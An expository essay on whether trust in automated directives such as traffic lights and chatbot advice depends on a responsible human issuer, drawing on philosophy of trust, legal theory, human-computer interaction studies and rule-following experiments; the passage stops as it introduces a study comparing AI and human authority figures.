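# Whether people need a responsible human behind an automated rule in order to trust it

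## What it means to trust a rule, and what an issuer adds

An automated directive is an instruction that reaches a person through a device, such as a traffic signal, a cockpit warning, a computer-generated tax demand, a route on a phone or a paragraph of advice from a chatbot. People follow such instructions throughout the day, mostly to their benefit and mostly without asking where they came from. Philosophers of trust and legal theorists disagree about the basis for this obedience. Some hold that anyone who trusts a device is trusting the people who built, run or authorised it. Others hold that a device can earn trust by working well, whoever made it. The disagreement mattered less when an official or engineer had approved nearly every instruction in advance. Some software now composes instructions on the spot, often without anyone approving them first.

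A driver stops at a red light at three in the morning and waits for green. She can see half a mile in every direction, nothing is coming, and there is no camera or police car. On a busy afternoon, the red light would mean that cross traffic had a green, which even a driver who cared nothing for the law would want to know. At the empty junction she can see for herself that the road is clear, so the light gives her no useful information, only an instruction. The puzzle is why she follows it, and whether it would matter to her if nobody had given it.

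### Directives and issuers

A directive is a message that tells someone what to do, such as a rule, an order or a piece of advice. This broad use of the word goes back to the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, whose *Directives and Norms* (1968) counted commands, requests, advice, legal rules and the rules of chess as directives, since each describes a pattern of behaviour and can, in the right circumstances, prompt people to carry it out. Von Wright (1963), in *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of *Norm and Action*, used the word more narrowly, for instructions about means to an end, such as heating a hut to make it habitable. He called orders and permissions "prescriptions".

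A red light is itself a directive, not just a reminder of the highway code. In *Ruling without Rules*, Lorini and Moroni (2020) describe the obligation to stop at a particular junction and moment as an individual norm, which depends on the general rules of the road but is distinct from them. They class traffic lights as "deontic artifacts", objects that people make to impose a duty or a prohibition. A row of chairs that a waiter sets across a doorway is also a deontic artifact. A speed bump is not, because it slows cars by jolting them and would do so even in a country without a highway code.

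Something has to turn a coloured lamp into an instruction. The issuer of a directive is the person or body whose act does so, as distinct from the device that displays or computes the directive. Von Wright gave this kind of act a name, "normative action", in *The Analysis of Norms*, a later chapter of the same book, and he allowed that the agent behind it may be impersonal, as when a magistracy makes by-laws or a corporation adopts statutes. At the junction the issuer is the highway authority that put the signal up under its legal powers. The grey control cabinet on the corner, which fixes the second at which red turns to green, is part of the device however clever it is. (Whether a machine could itself perform the act of ordering or advising is a dispute of its own.)

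An issuer is answerable if people can ask it for reasons, blame it, and make it correct errors or pay for them. An issuer may meet only some of these conditions. Some offices, for example, answer every complaint politely but never pay for their errors.

The issuer matters more for some directives than for others. Ross observed that if a man reports receiving an order or some advice, it is fair to ask from whom, and "no one" is not a reasonable answer. But "Open the tin by using a coin" is only information phrased as an imperative. Anyone who doubts it can try the coin, and the more a hearer can test for himself, the less he depends on the speaker. A doctor's advice is harder to separate from the doctor, because she cannot hand over the training behind it and may have to weigh a longer life against a better one on the patient's behalf.

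### Trust as a forecast and trust as a claim

Immanuel Kant's neighbours in Königsberg supposedly timed their day by his walk. Annette Baier used the story in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) to show that relying on a person is not yet trusting him. Had Kant overslept, his neighbours might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, for he owed them no walk. Martin Hollis, in *Trust within Reason* (1998), marked the two attitudes as predictive and normative. Predictive trust is reliance based only on a forecast that the source will perform well. Normative trust includes an expectation of what the source owes the person who relies on it, so that failure counts as a wrong and not only as a disappointment. (Some authors use the second phrase differently: for Alfano (2015), in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, it means trust that works as it should.)

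Many philosophers hold that relying on a machine is only a matter of predicting what it will do. Richard Holton wrote in 1994 that we feel disappointed when a machine fails us but betrayed when a person does. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that one can trust only things with wills. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, quotes both and disagrees with them.

Nickel first rejects an obvious repair, which is to say that trust in a bridge is really trust in its builders and in the officials who maintain it. On that view, the driver at the junction would trust the highway authority rather than the light. Nickel argues that we can trust something to perform in a certain way only if we could rely on that thing itself to perform in that way. When he turns the key of his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire, and no Honda employee fires it, so he must be trusting the car to do this.

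Instead of the repair, Nickel offers the Entitlement Account, on which to trust a thing is to rely on it while holding that the reliance is worthwhile and that one is entitled to the performance. His evidence is that people get angry at a computer that will not print the last chapter of a dissertation, whereas a failed forecast should leave them puzzled. Not every disappointed hope justifies anger. A gambler who bet on heads has no licence to be angry at a coin that lands tails, but the same coin might fairly annoy him if a vending machine refused it, because it was supposed to work there. Nickel insists that "supposed to" is weaker than a right against anybody. A user whose word processor loses a saved file may be angry at the program even though no person had a duty to preserve that file.

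The ignition argument applies poorly to directives. An ignition firing is an event in an engine, and it is the same event no matter whose act it is. An instruction to stop is different, because it makes sense to say that the highway authority gives it by means of the lamp, much as a general can give an order by letter. The evidence from anger also has a weakness, which Nickel half concedes in a footnote. Aggression toward objects is often a substitute for aggression toward people, so someone who kicks a ticket machine may be angry at the company.

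*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) takes the opposite side and applies it to artificial intelligence. It criticises the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, which listed the technology itself, alongside its makers and its social setting, among the things that should be trustworthy. Ryan says that a person who trusts another has confidence in them, believes them competent and is vulnerable to what they do. All of this can be true of trust in AI. But on the two richer accounts of trust, failure may also amount to betrayal, and the trusted party must act from goodwill or from a commitment to the relationship. AI meets neither condition, Ryan argues, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. He regards the remaining "rational" account, which treats trust as simply a calculation about performance, as an account of reliance.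 He concludes that people can rely on AI but not trust it, and he thinks that blurring the two lets developers avoid responsibility.

Mark Coeckelbergh had suggested a less strict view, in which people place a "quasi-trust" in machines that look like social partners. Ryan answers that this trust is misplaced. His conclusion follows if one accepts his definition, but it doesn't settle what people feel toward a device or whether they would be less likely to follow the device if they agreed with him.

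Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, treats the choice of definition as partly a practical matter. Under the narrow definition, only agents can be trusted, which makes it hard to express *distrust* of a machine. He also reports a later proposal by Nickel, under which trusting a medical AI means expecting the system to serve its purpose and blaming its designer if it fails. At the junction, people would expect the light to be right and complain to the city when it is stuck.

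### Deference, and a trap in the question

The driver also defers to the light, which neither forecast nor claim quite captures. Deference means treating a directive as a reason to comply without first checking its merits, so she stops without working out whether stopping is sensible. The standard analysis comes from Joseph Raz, who argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, rather than being added to them. A driver who reasons that the road is clear but the fine is steep, and therefore waits, is not deferring, because she has weighed the light along with everything else.

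Raz also proposed a test for when deference is legitimate. A person must do better at following the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the directive than by judging for herself. Deferring at a single empty junction seems to fail this test, since she can see that nothing is coming. The usual defence is that the test applies to a policy and not to a single night, because drivers who decide for themselves which junctions are empty will sometimes be wrong. Either way, the test doesn't require anyone to be answerable, and a sufficiently good device could pass it. But in "Authority, Law and Morality" (1985) Raz added a precondition that a directive can bind with authority only if it is, or at least purports to be, somebody's view of how its subjects ought to behave. This is a weak requirement for an issuer, since the appearance of one would satisfy it.

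The logician Józef Maria Bocheński distinguished epistemic authority, over what someone believes, from deontic authority, over what someone does. In his example, a skilled lieutenant must accept a dim major's order as binding but need not believe that it makes tactical sense. Both kinds of authority are relative to a person and a field, so a chemistry professor's standing in chemistry gives students no reason to accept his opinions on the Vietnam War. A navigation app has at most epistemic authority about routes, while a red light on an empty road has only deontic authority.

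This difference affects how much an issuer adds. People can trust an epistemic authority on its track record alone. They accept a thermometer's reading without thinking about who made it, and they are right to if it has been accurate. An order is neither true nor false, so it is hard to say what its track record would consist of. One can ask whether obeying has turned out well, but that treats the order as advice. So if an issuer is necessary anywhere, it should be for orders.

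People can also defer without trust. *Computer Says No*, a dissertation on the authority of digital technology (Weggemans, 2025), describes tourists who cycled into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam because their navigation showed a bicycle lane there. One told a television reporter that he had seen the red signs and remembered thinking he was not allowed in. He went in anyway, and afterwards blamed Apple. He had reasons to shift the blame when explaining himself on television, so his account of what he was thinking deserves some caution. But Weggemans also finds other cases in which people carry out a computer's instruction while believing it is wrong.

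Whether trust in a rule needs a responsible human can depend simply on the definition of trust. If trust means normative trust, and normative trust includes holding someone answerable, the answer is yes by definition, and no experiment could overturn it. If trust means a forecast, the answer is no, also by definition. The open question is whether a person can defer to a directive, treating it as settling what to do, while believing that nobody issued it.

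C. Thi Nguyen, as Viehoff describes his account, holds that to trust something is to rely on it without pausing to question whether it will come through. He applies this to climbing ropes and the ground underfoot, which have no issuer. But a climber's unquestioning attitude to her rope amounts to a settled belief that it will hold, and a rope gives no instructions. Nguyen's examples therefore show that people can stop checking something that has no issuer, but not that they can feel bound by it.

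### Three claims and the evidence for them

The popular thought that people follow machines because they take a human to be behind them contains three separate claims.

The belief claim is that people who follow automated directives currently assume that a human is responsible for those directives. The driver at the junction probably isn't thinking about the highway authority, so "assume" has to cover things she would be surprised to find false. The claim would gain support if followers, asked during the interaction, attributed the directive to a person or institution, or were surprised to learn that there was none behind it. Followers who had no such expectation would count against it. Blame after an accident is poor evidence either way, because a person who needs a culprit will look for one, and the cyclist may have thought of Apple for the first time in the tunnel.

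The dependence claim is that people would trust or comply less if they believed that no responsible human stood behind the directive. It can be false even when the belief claim is true, since people may assume there is an issuer without caring about it. Testing the dependence claim requires giving two groups the same directive, with the same accuracy, and varying only whether they think anyone is answerable for it. Lower compliance in the group that thinks nobody is answerable supports the claim, and equal compliance is evidence against it if participants believed what they were told. It is difficult to vary only that belief. A driver told that nobody is responsible for a signal may infer that nobody maintains it, which also changes what she expects to happen at the signal. Behaviour is also an imperfect sign of deference. A person may accept an order as binding and fail to carry it out,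 or carry it out from habit or fear without accepting it as binding. Partly to remove such motives, behavioural economists have built a laboratory version of the red light in which waiting costs participants money.

The entitlement claim is that trust in an automated directive is justified *only if* some human or institution is answerable for it. Surveys cannot establish this, because people may trust things they shouldn't. A case supports the claim if an accurate system wrongs someone who then has nobody to turn to, and that lack by itself seems to make the earlier trust unreasonable. A case of plainly reasonable trust with nobody answerable counts against it. Nickel's account has a similar name, but it provides an argument against the claim. He points out that people in a technological society cannot check most of what they use, and that doubts about one device make sense only against a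 background of confident reliance on the rest. He concludes that people are justified in relying on a device unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. A defender of the entitlement claim can accept this and reply that having nobody answerable is such a reason.

The phrase "no responsible human" is ambiguous, which makes all of the claims ambiguous too. If a prankster bolted the traffic signal to its pole, it has no lawful issuer. If the city installed it and adaptive software chose this red at this moment, there is an issuer, but nobody decided that this driver should stop. If the city installed it and the law protects the city from every complaint, the issuer exists but is not answerable. A driver might accept a red light chosen by software but still ignore one installed by a prankster.

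### "No imperative without an imperator"

Legal theorists argued over a version of this question long before chatbots. In 1937 the German philosopher Walter Dubislav summed up one side as "no imperative without an imperator", meaning that there is no command without a commander. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen adopted the idea in his late work, from about 1960 on, and extended it to every norm. He held that a norm is the meaning of an act of will aimed at someone else's behaviour, so there can be no norm without such an act.

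Kelsen concluded that norms do not follow from one another by logic, because acts of will do not. On his view, a general rule that thieves shall go to prison does not yield the norm that this thief shall go to prison until a judge decides so. Critics such as Ota Weinberger attacked this conclusion. A red light at an empty junction at three in the morning is awkward for Kelsen's theory. If each red light is an individual norm, as Lorini and Moroni hold, and nobody wills each one, then either the light imposes no duty or the will that set up the signal extends to everything it later displays. The second reading is natural for a signal on a fixed timer, but strained when the people who installed the system could not have predicted its output.

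The standard counterexample to the slogan is custom. In Finland, von Wright reports, people thank their hosts at the end of a meal, and a guest who doesn't meets with disapproval, though nobody issued this rule. Von Wright traced prescriptions, including most traffic rules, to the will of a norm-giver, but he called customs "anonymous norms" and allowed at most that their authority is the community, past and present. Kelsen similarly argued that once a practice has lasted, members of the community come to want one another to keep it up, and that this amounts to a collective will. His argument preserves the slogan by counting as "will" much that no one decided.

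Ross denied that even statutes have a commander. His example was the prohibition of manslaughter in the Danish Criminal Code of 1930. Most of its framers had died by the time he wrote. None of them could simply command what he thought fit, since each had only one vote in a long procedure and took part only because he held an office that other laws had created. Other people enforce the rule. Ross called legal rules "quasi-commands" because no single person or group formulates the rule, applies the sanctions and also enjoys the citizen's respect. He wrote that the legislator as a single person is a fiction, but that people readily believe in it because they are used to ascribing decisions to individuals. If he is right about that habit, the belief claim could be true of directives that have no issuer.

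His argument damages the idea of a commander more than the idea of an issuer, since a legislature with no single will can still repeal a bad law and a state can still pay compensation. Custom is a harder case for the idea of an issuer, because people defer to it even though there is no office to complain to. But a custom always involves people who expect others to follow it. An ungrateful guest sits among people who expect gratitude and will think less of him if he doesn't show it. Custom therefore shows that people can defer to a rule without an issuer, but not that they can do so when nobody cares whether the rule is followed.

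### How traffic law handles the red light

Traffic law has to settle in practice what the theorists left open, because courts cannot call the highway engineer to testify about every ticket. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, requires drivers to obey official traffic-control devices, which it defines as devices that a public body or official with jurisdiction put in place. On its own, this definition would require the prosecution to prove who authorised the light in every case. The Code therefore presumes that a lawful authority placed any signal whose position roughly conforms to the statute, unless competent evidence shows otherwise. It also presumes that the device itself meets the legal requirements. Florida, among other states, has enacted both presumptions in nearly the same words.

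The presumption is a rule about proof in court, so it neither requires the driver to believe anything about the highway authority nor shows that she does. It lets her obey the signal first and leave the question of who authorised it for later. That question still matters, because if she can show that no public body authorised the signal, it was never an official device and she had no duty to obey it as one, though she still had her ordinary duty to drive with care. The law therefore makes an issuer a condition of the obligation even where nobody checks for one. A counterfeit signal looks exactly like a real one to a driver, which is presumably why the Code also forbids imitations and lets the authorities remove them without notice.

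## Whether people think of the programmer when a computer speaks

What a driver assumes about the authority behind a red light is a psychological question. Psychologists have studied such assumptions mainly with machines that talk, because a person who answers one has to address someone or something, and an experimenter can try to find out who or what that is.

### Manners toward a computer

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, argued that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described experiments in which people who knew computers well found a computer's praise more convincing when it praised another computer than when it praised itself, much as they would with a person. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, which Nass published with colleagues the next year, found that very slight cues produced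 such judgments and that participants treated different voices as distinct agents.

Dinner guests are kinder about the soup when their host asks than when a neighbour asks the next day. In one experiment, Nass and colleagues tested whether people show computers the same tact. They had thirty people do a task with a text-based computer and then asked them how well it had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on a different but identical one, and some with pencil and paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher, and their ratings varied less. A second study, with thirty people and talking computers, had the same result.

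Participants probably weren't being polite to avoid insulting whoever wrote the program. The same people had presumably programmed both of the identical computers, so a participant who wanted to spare their feelings had as much reason to be kind on the second machine as on the first. This is a good argument, though it relies on data from about ten people per condition. If participants had been thinking of the programmer, that would have been strong evidence for the belief claim, since they would have had a human in mind even during a dull laboratory task.

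### A programmer, or a person in the next room

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the programmer explanation directly by comparing two competing models. In the source model, the user responds to the computer itself. In the medium model, the computer is more like a telephone, and the user responds to an unseen programmer or an imagined person in another room. In their first study, all participants had the same interaction, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were interacting with the software's programmers.

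If the medium model is right, people in the computer group already had a programmer in mind and the other group learned nothing new from the announcement, so the two groups should have responded alike. If users respond to the computer itself, the groups had different partners and should have responded differently. Sundar and Nass found significant differences between the groups. They found differences again in a second study, which replaced the programmer with a hypothetical "networker", a person supposedly communicating through the machine. They concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source of information.

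Later experiments used a live person in place of the programmer. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had people type to a computer that gave scripted replies, and told them that their partner was either a program or a person in the next room. Participants wrote differently depending on which they believed. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) staged a mock job interview and told participants that the interviewer was either a human or an artificially intelligent computer. Participants smiled more and gave more of other social signals when they thought the interviewer was human, although the interview was the same. So people who are told they are dealing with a computer do not usually behave as if someone were typing at the other end.

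These differences are hard to reconcile with one reading of the "media equation", the thesis Nass had put forward with Byron Reeves. If people treated computers exactly as they treat people, it should make no difference which they thought they were talking to. The robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck thinks nobody held the thesis in that form. In *The Dorian Gray Refutation* (2023), he points out that filmgoers cry at films they know to be films, and says that Reeves and Nass would probably reject the summary "media = real life". On a milder reading, people apply social habits to computers, but fewer of them or less strongly than they do with people.

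The inference from Sundar and Nass's result is sound about what people respond to, but people also assume many things they are not responding to. Someone who files a tax return online assumes that the tax office employs people. She would probably write differently if a banner told her that she was now corresponding with its officials, but this would not show that she had believed the office had no staff.

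The announcement that participants were "interacting" with the programmer may also have led them to picture him reading their answers as they gave them, which would be reason enough to change the answers, although a programmer finishes his work before the user sits down and normally never learns what she typed. Participants may also have had a different human in mind. The obvious responsible person in a university laboratory is the experimenter, who is down the corridor whichever group a participant is in. If both groups assumed that the experimenter was responsible, comparing them would not reveal it.

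### Talking to the dummy

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, suggest how a person can address a machine while knowing that a human is behind it. People greet robots, hand them things and chat with them, even though they know the robots are made of metal and plastic. Clark and Fischer propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of an agent, as they would a statue or a hand puppet. The viewer can attend to the machinery, to the figure it presents, or to the character the figure depicts, and can switch between them in seconds. At a reception in Denmark, a woman they call Beth returned a robot's toast, then turned to a friend and spoke to him in Danish, a language the robot hadn't used, which would have been rude if the robot had been a human waiter.

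Their best example, which predates social robots, is a 1964 television exchange between Candice Bergen and Charlie McCarthy, the dummy of her father, the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen. Charlie asked her to go dancing, and she told him it was a great idea and suggested the watusi. She was answering Charlie, though she knew her father was working the dummy.

Sundar and Nass's experiment could be run on this act by telling half the guests that they will be talking to Charlie and the other half that they will be talking to Mr Bergen. The two groups would surely talk differently, but no adult in either would believe that the dummy thought up its own lines. If Clark and Fischer are right about robots and computers, a user can likewise respond to the machine as the source and still assume that a human is responsible for what it says.

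They call these humans the "authorities" and borrow a distinction from the law of agency, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal. If Susan, who serves at Goldberg's Bakery, insults a customer, the customer will blame Susan but hold the bakery legally responsible. They suggest that most social robots are in Susan's position. A pupil whose robot tutor makes mistakes in mathematics may blame the tutor but will hold the school or the robotics company responsible. If the humanoid robot Asimo dents a man's car, he will seek damages from whoever is in charge of Asimo.

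This is the belief claim, or close to it, but Clark and Fischer qualify it. They say that most people recognise the authorities "on reflection" and that many are aware "to some degree" of whom the robot answers to. Because a robot's controls are hidden, sophisticated users may think of programmers and manufacturers while others "may have no idea". Clark and Fischer also give less evidence here than in the rest of their paper. The bakery and the dented car are invented examples, and for the tutor they cite one study, by Belanche and colleagues (2020). The best sign that people think of a human *during* an interaction is that they sometimes suspect someone nearby is operating the robot by remote control. They are often right, since experimenters commonly do this. But suspecting a hidden operator doesn't show whether they also think of the manufacturer.

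Some people don't treat a robot as a speaker. Clark and Fischer describe a robot receptionist in a university building that exchanged typed messages with visitors. About half the visitors opened with a greeting, and they were also more polite and more inclined to small talk. The rest went straight to their question, as they would at an information kiosk. Greeting rates vary widely elsewhere too. In one study, 97 per cent of young participants returned a robot's greeting and handshake. In a concert hall, 78 per cent of people greeted a robot back, while in a laboratory only 40 per cent returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting. Sundar and Nass's two models leave out people who use the machine like a kiosk, who may want a fact from it without thinking that anyone is telling it to them.

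People also don't seem to need to imagine a character before they trust a system. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictitious products, such as two legal advisers or two language tutors. Each pair had one product described in human terms, as something that knows, decides or tells, and one described in mechanical terms. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the product that sounded human, though there were exceptions. Of the 111 people in one study who preferred a recommender called IntelliTrade, 71 had read the version that made it sound like a thinker. But participants only read short pitches, which varied how human a product sounded but not who would answer for it.

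### Owners, pets and unpredictable machines

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Clark and Fischer's article with 29 commentaries, of which *The second-order problem of other minds*, by Friedman and Tasimi (2023), matters most for the belief claim. Friedman and Tasimi grant that the owner of the dented car would seek money from the robot's owner. But people also make dog owners pay for what their dogs do, though nobody thinks the dogs are depictions. Some legal systems likewise held slaveholders liable for harm done by the people they enslaved. So making the robot's owner pay doesn't show that people see the robot as a kind of puppet. They may see it as a real agent with limited abilities and little moral standing.

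The comparison separates performing an act from being responsible for it, which the puppet example runs together. Edgar Bergen is responsible for what Charlie says because he is the one saying it, whereas a dog's owner is responsible for a bite even though the bite was not his act. Someone who follows a robot's instruction could think of the robot's maker as the person speaking through it or as the person who must pay if it does damage. The maker would be the issuer of the instruction only in the first case. The belief claim requires only a responsible human, so it could be true of people who think of robots as they think of dogs, but it would then do little to explain why they take a robot's words as an instruction.

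Franklin, Awad and colleagues (2023), in *Unpredictable robots elicit responsibility attributions*, object that people also hold the machine responsible. They cite an experiment by Furlough and colleagues (2021), in which participants gave robots described as autonomous nearly as much responsibility as they gave humans. When a driver and an automated car both make mistakes, people blame the driver more but also blame the car. In 2018 a portrait generated by a learning algorithm sold at auction for $432,500, and many people gave the machine credit for it. They think Clark and Fischer's model works for machines whose behaviour the makers can predict, but less well for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves its developers had not foreseen.

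Blaming the machine need not reduce blame for its makers. Franklin and colleagues warn against treating responsibility as a pie, where a bigger slice for the robot leaves less for everyone else. But they also cite Jörling and colleagues (2019), who found that people think an operator has less control over a more autonomous technology and therefore give him less credit when things go well. The two points are compatible, because the operator loses credit for seeming to have less control, not because the robot has taken some of it. If the same holds for blame, people should be less likely to assume that a human is responsible as machines become harder to predict.

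Several commentators had said that people see robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer reply in *On depicting social agents* (2023) that saying something is "seen as" a real agent implies that it isn't one. Robots may not be real agents, but the critics were making a claim about how people see them. Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, had asked for the philosophical claim that robots are depictions to be separated from the psychological claim that people think of them that way.

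Clark and Fischer also say in their reply that people will agree in a survey that a programmable pillow has "a mind of its own", but they think the same people would deny that it *literally* has one. Answers about blame should be treated with the same caution. A pupil who says that a computer tutor got a sum wrong may mean no more than a cook who says that the oven ruined the cake. Even a robot's name can be ambiguous. In a study of ninety children and teenagers who had spent a quarter of an hour with a robot called Robovie, 60 per cent said that Robovie had feelings and 89 per cent said that a person could sell Robovie. Clark and Fischer think the question about feelings brings the character to mind, while the question about selling brings the machine to mind. A survey that asks whether "the robot" is to blame may therefore collect answers about both.

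They say little about unpredictable machines. They mention Franklin and colleagues only among commentators who speculate about the future, and recall that Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, predicted in about 1970 that people would be able to talk with computers within twenty years. They write that fifty years later there was still no such computer. Language models have made that remark out of date, and they make the objection about unpredictability more pressing. The programmer in Sundar and Nass's experiment could have written the words on the screen, but no one at the company behind a language model wrote the sentence that a user is reading, and often no one there will ever read it. A user who wants to hold a human responsible has to look to the company that put the model into service. Whether a court will agree with her is a separate question, which has come up with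 an airline's chatbot.

### Engineers who stand behind a bridge

Philip Nickel, whose defence of trust in devices came up earlier, holds in *Trust in engineering* that blame after an accident reveals whom one was already inclined to trust. On his account, the user trusts the technology and, through it, the engineer. A driver relies directly on the bridge, and unidentified engineers, who she presumes designed it with suitable care, "stand behind" it. She needn't know who they are or think about them as she crosses. This account is consistent with his denial that trust in a device is *only* trust in its makers.

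His main example is the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, which killed dozens of workers. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had taken a cantilever design beyond its proven range without enough testing, and was out of touch with the people on site who could see the structure straining. By one account, the disaster seriously damaged public confidence in the whole engineering profession. Many new Canadian engineers still take a pledge of responsibility and receive a ring as a reminder of it.

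The bridge fell during construction, before any member of the public had relied on it, and what people lost was confidence in *other* engineers' work. This is better evidence for Nickel than anger at Cooper would be, since it suggests that people's attitude to bridges in general had depended on what they thought engineers were like. But someone whose trust was purely a prediction would have reacted the same way. If one respected engineer could skip the tests, the next bridge might fall too, and she could conclude this without feeling that anyone had broken a commitment to her.

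Nickel writes that after more recent failures, such as Volkswagen's emissions scandal and the collapse of the motorway bridge in Genoa, people distrusted the companies and government oversight bodies instead of, or in addition to, engineers as a profession. He attributes the change to responsibility being shared more widely. During the twentieth century, states took charge of managing technological risk, and later they handed part of the supervision to auditors and to the companies' own internal controls. He thinks trust spread out in the same way, and suggests that people who find this too impersonal may attach their trust to a smart device or to a celebrity founder such as Steve Jobs.

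A simpler explanation is that people blame whoever inquiries and newspapers say was at fault, which in the Volkswagen case was a company. They may have had no view about Volkswagen's management when they bought their cars. Nickel's inference from blame to earlier trust therefore needs support from what people did or expected before the failure.

### The institution that tested the machine

In *Trusting the (ro)botic other*, Paul de Laat (2016) suggests that, before any failure, trust in a robot would ordinarily grow slowly, as people watched how it performed. But people meet many robots inside institutions, and if they trust the institution, they also trust it to have tested its machines in the "back corridors" before using them on the public. They therefore treat the robot as trustworthy from the start. De Laat calls such places "zones of trust" and says that, strictly speaking, users rely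 on the overall accountability of the institution. A patient might let an unfamiliar machine take her blood in a hospital without being able to name anyone who had tested it, yet refuse the same machine in a shopping arcade.

In this report's terms, the patient's trust in the machine can stay predictive while her trust in the hospital is normative. De Laat makes a similar division for teams of robots and human operators. He argues that trust between the operators and their machines remains non-normative, but that outsiders may come to trust the team normatively, provided that a human member deals with them. On this view, outsiders don't also need to see a human behind the machine itself.

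Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that members of the public cannot judge each artificial intelligence system that affects them and often don't know that one is involved. But people can trust or distrust the system of rules that binds the companies, together with the powers that enforce it. Knowles and Richards insist that this is different from trusting the companies. They compare it to medicine, where a patient assumes that a stranger in a white coat is a doctor and relies on the profession to make that assumption safe. It remains safe only while people can see that the profession punishes those who break its rules. Knowles and Richards therefore attribute public distrust of AI to underdeveloped regulation, and argue that it has little to do with whether people understand how the systems work.

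The argument is theoretical, and one of its premises no longer holds for all AI. Knowles and Richards wrote in 2021 that AI was unlike an app that people pick from an app store, and that the public was subject to it without choosing it. This is still true of software that screens loan applications, but not of chatbots, which people choose to download and consult, often for advice they could have sought elsewhere. Heavy voluntary use does not refute Knowles and Richards, because people can use what they distrust. But it means that people will follow a machine's advice without a visible regulator, whether or not one would increase their trust.

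De Laat's account suggests how to look for the belief without waiting for an accident. A patient who relies on the hospital's testing without thinking about it would show no sign of this while using the machine. But if she learned that the hospital had never tested it and that nobody there would answer for it, she would be surprised and might take her arm away. Sundar and Nass told people that there was a programmer, and Shechtman and Horowitz told them that there was a person next door. To find out whether users had been counting on someone, an experimenter would have to tell them that no one was responsible for the machine.

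## A costly rule set by ChatGPT

Behavioural economists have come close to running that experiment, using a laboratory version of the red light at the empty junction. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov introduced it in 2016 as the traffic-light task. Each participant steered a figure past traffic lights that started red and later turned green, and earned more the sooner the figure arrived. The experimenters set a rule to wait for the green light but did not penalise anyone who broke it. There was no cross traffic, and jumping a light harmed nobody. Even so, 62.5 per cent of participants followed the rule.

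*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them online. In the simpler version of the task, participants start with 20 money units and lose one each second while they move a circle to a single red light and then to a finishing line. Following the rule cost them about half of what they could have earned, but between 55 and 70 per cent followed it in the basic experiments.

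Some of them probably hadn't realised they could go. Compliance was 70.0 per cent among people who went straight to the task, but 57.8 per cent among those who first answered questions about how the payment worked. Familiarity with real traffic lights doesn't seem to explain the remaining compliance. In an abstract version, the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, and 59.7 per cent of participants did so after answering the payment questions.

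This kind of rule suits the dependence claim well, because an issuer should matter most for orders and the laboratory rule is purely an order. A participant who understands the payments cannot take "wait for green" as advice on earning more, because she knows that waiting will earn her less.

### Four reasons to wait

Gächter and colleagues use a framework they call CRISP to explain compliance, written as C = f(R, I, S, P). C is conformity with the rule, and the other letters stand for respect for rules, incentives, social expectations and social preferences. The formula means that conformity depends on all four, but it doesn't specify how they combine.

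The incentives (I) are what the person herself gains or loses by complying, including any punishment for breaking the rule. In the basic task they are negative, because waiting costs money and jumping the light carries no penalty. Social preferences (P) are her concern for what happens to other people, and they don't apply here because her choice affects nobody else. If people still comply, the remaining possible reasons in the framework are S and R.

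Social expectations (S) are either normative beliefs, about what most other people would approve of, or descriptive beliefs, about what they actually do. Even this pointless rule produced both. Of 99 people asked to judge the task from outside, nearly 80 per cent thought that others would call waiting very appropriate, and 90 per cent thought that others would call jumping the light inappropriate. The median guess in a separate group was that 60 per cent of participants had waited.

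To test whether people act on their expectations, Gächter and colleagues asked participants to choose in advance whether they would follow the rule in each of five scenarios, which ranged from almost nobody disapproving of rule-breaking to almost everybody. Average compliance rose from 35 to 56 per cent as disapproval increased. When the scenarios instead varied how many others followed the rule, compliance rose from about 29 to 56 per cent.

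Intrinsic respect for rules (R) means following a rule regardless of what others do or think, and regardless of incentives or harm to anyone. Gächter and colleagues estimated it as the share of people who complied in all five scenarios, which was about one in five.

The researchers also added the two reasons to comply that the basic task had left out. Without either reason, 55 per cent of participants had followed the rule and waited. When breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, compliance rose to 61 per cent, an increase of about seven percentage points before rounding. Adding a 10 per cent risk of losing all earnings made almost no further difference, but a 90 per cent risk raised compliance to 78 per cent.

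CRISP has no term for the person who made the rule. If the framework is complete, the dependence claim looks doubtful, because people follow rules out of respect for the rule and regard for one another, whoever issued it. But some of what CRISP calls respect for the rule (R) could be respect for its issuer, because R is measured as whatever the other motives don't explain. The scenarios varied what other participants did or thought, not what the researchers wanted. Someone who waited because the researchers had asked her to would therefore have waited in all five scenarios and been counted as having intrinsic respect for rules.

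Online workers may fear that a researcher will refuse to approve their work if they disobey. Gächter and colleagues repeated the task with 103 students in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham, and 60.2 per cent complied. They took the similarity to the online rate as evidence against such a fear. But the replication is only partly relevant here, because the experimenters knew who the students were, which made the human issuer more prominent.

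### Twenty coins

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) varied who chose the rule. They recruited Americans in December 2025 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants did the coins task, a variant of the traffic-light task. Each participant sees 20 coins, each worth ten cents, and one disappears every second until she presses a stop button. The screen also shows a minus sign that will change to a plus at some point. The rule is to press the button only after the sign has changed.

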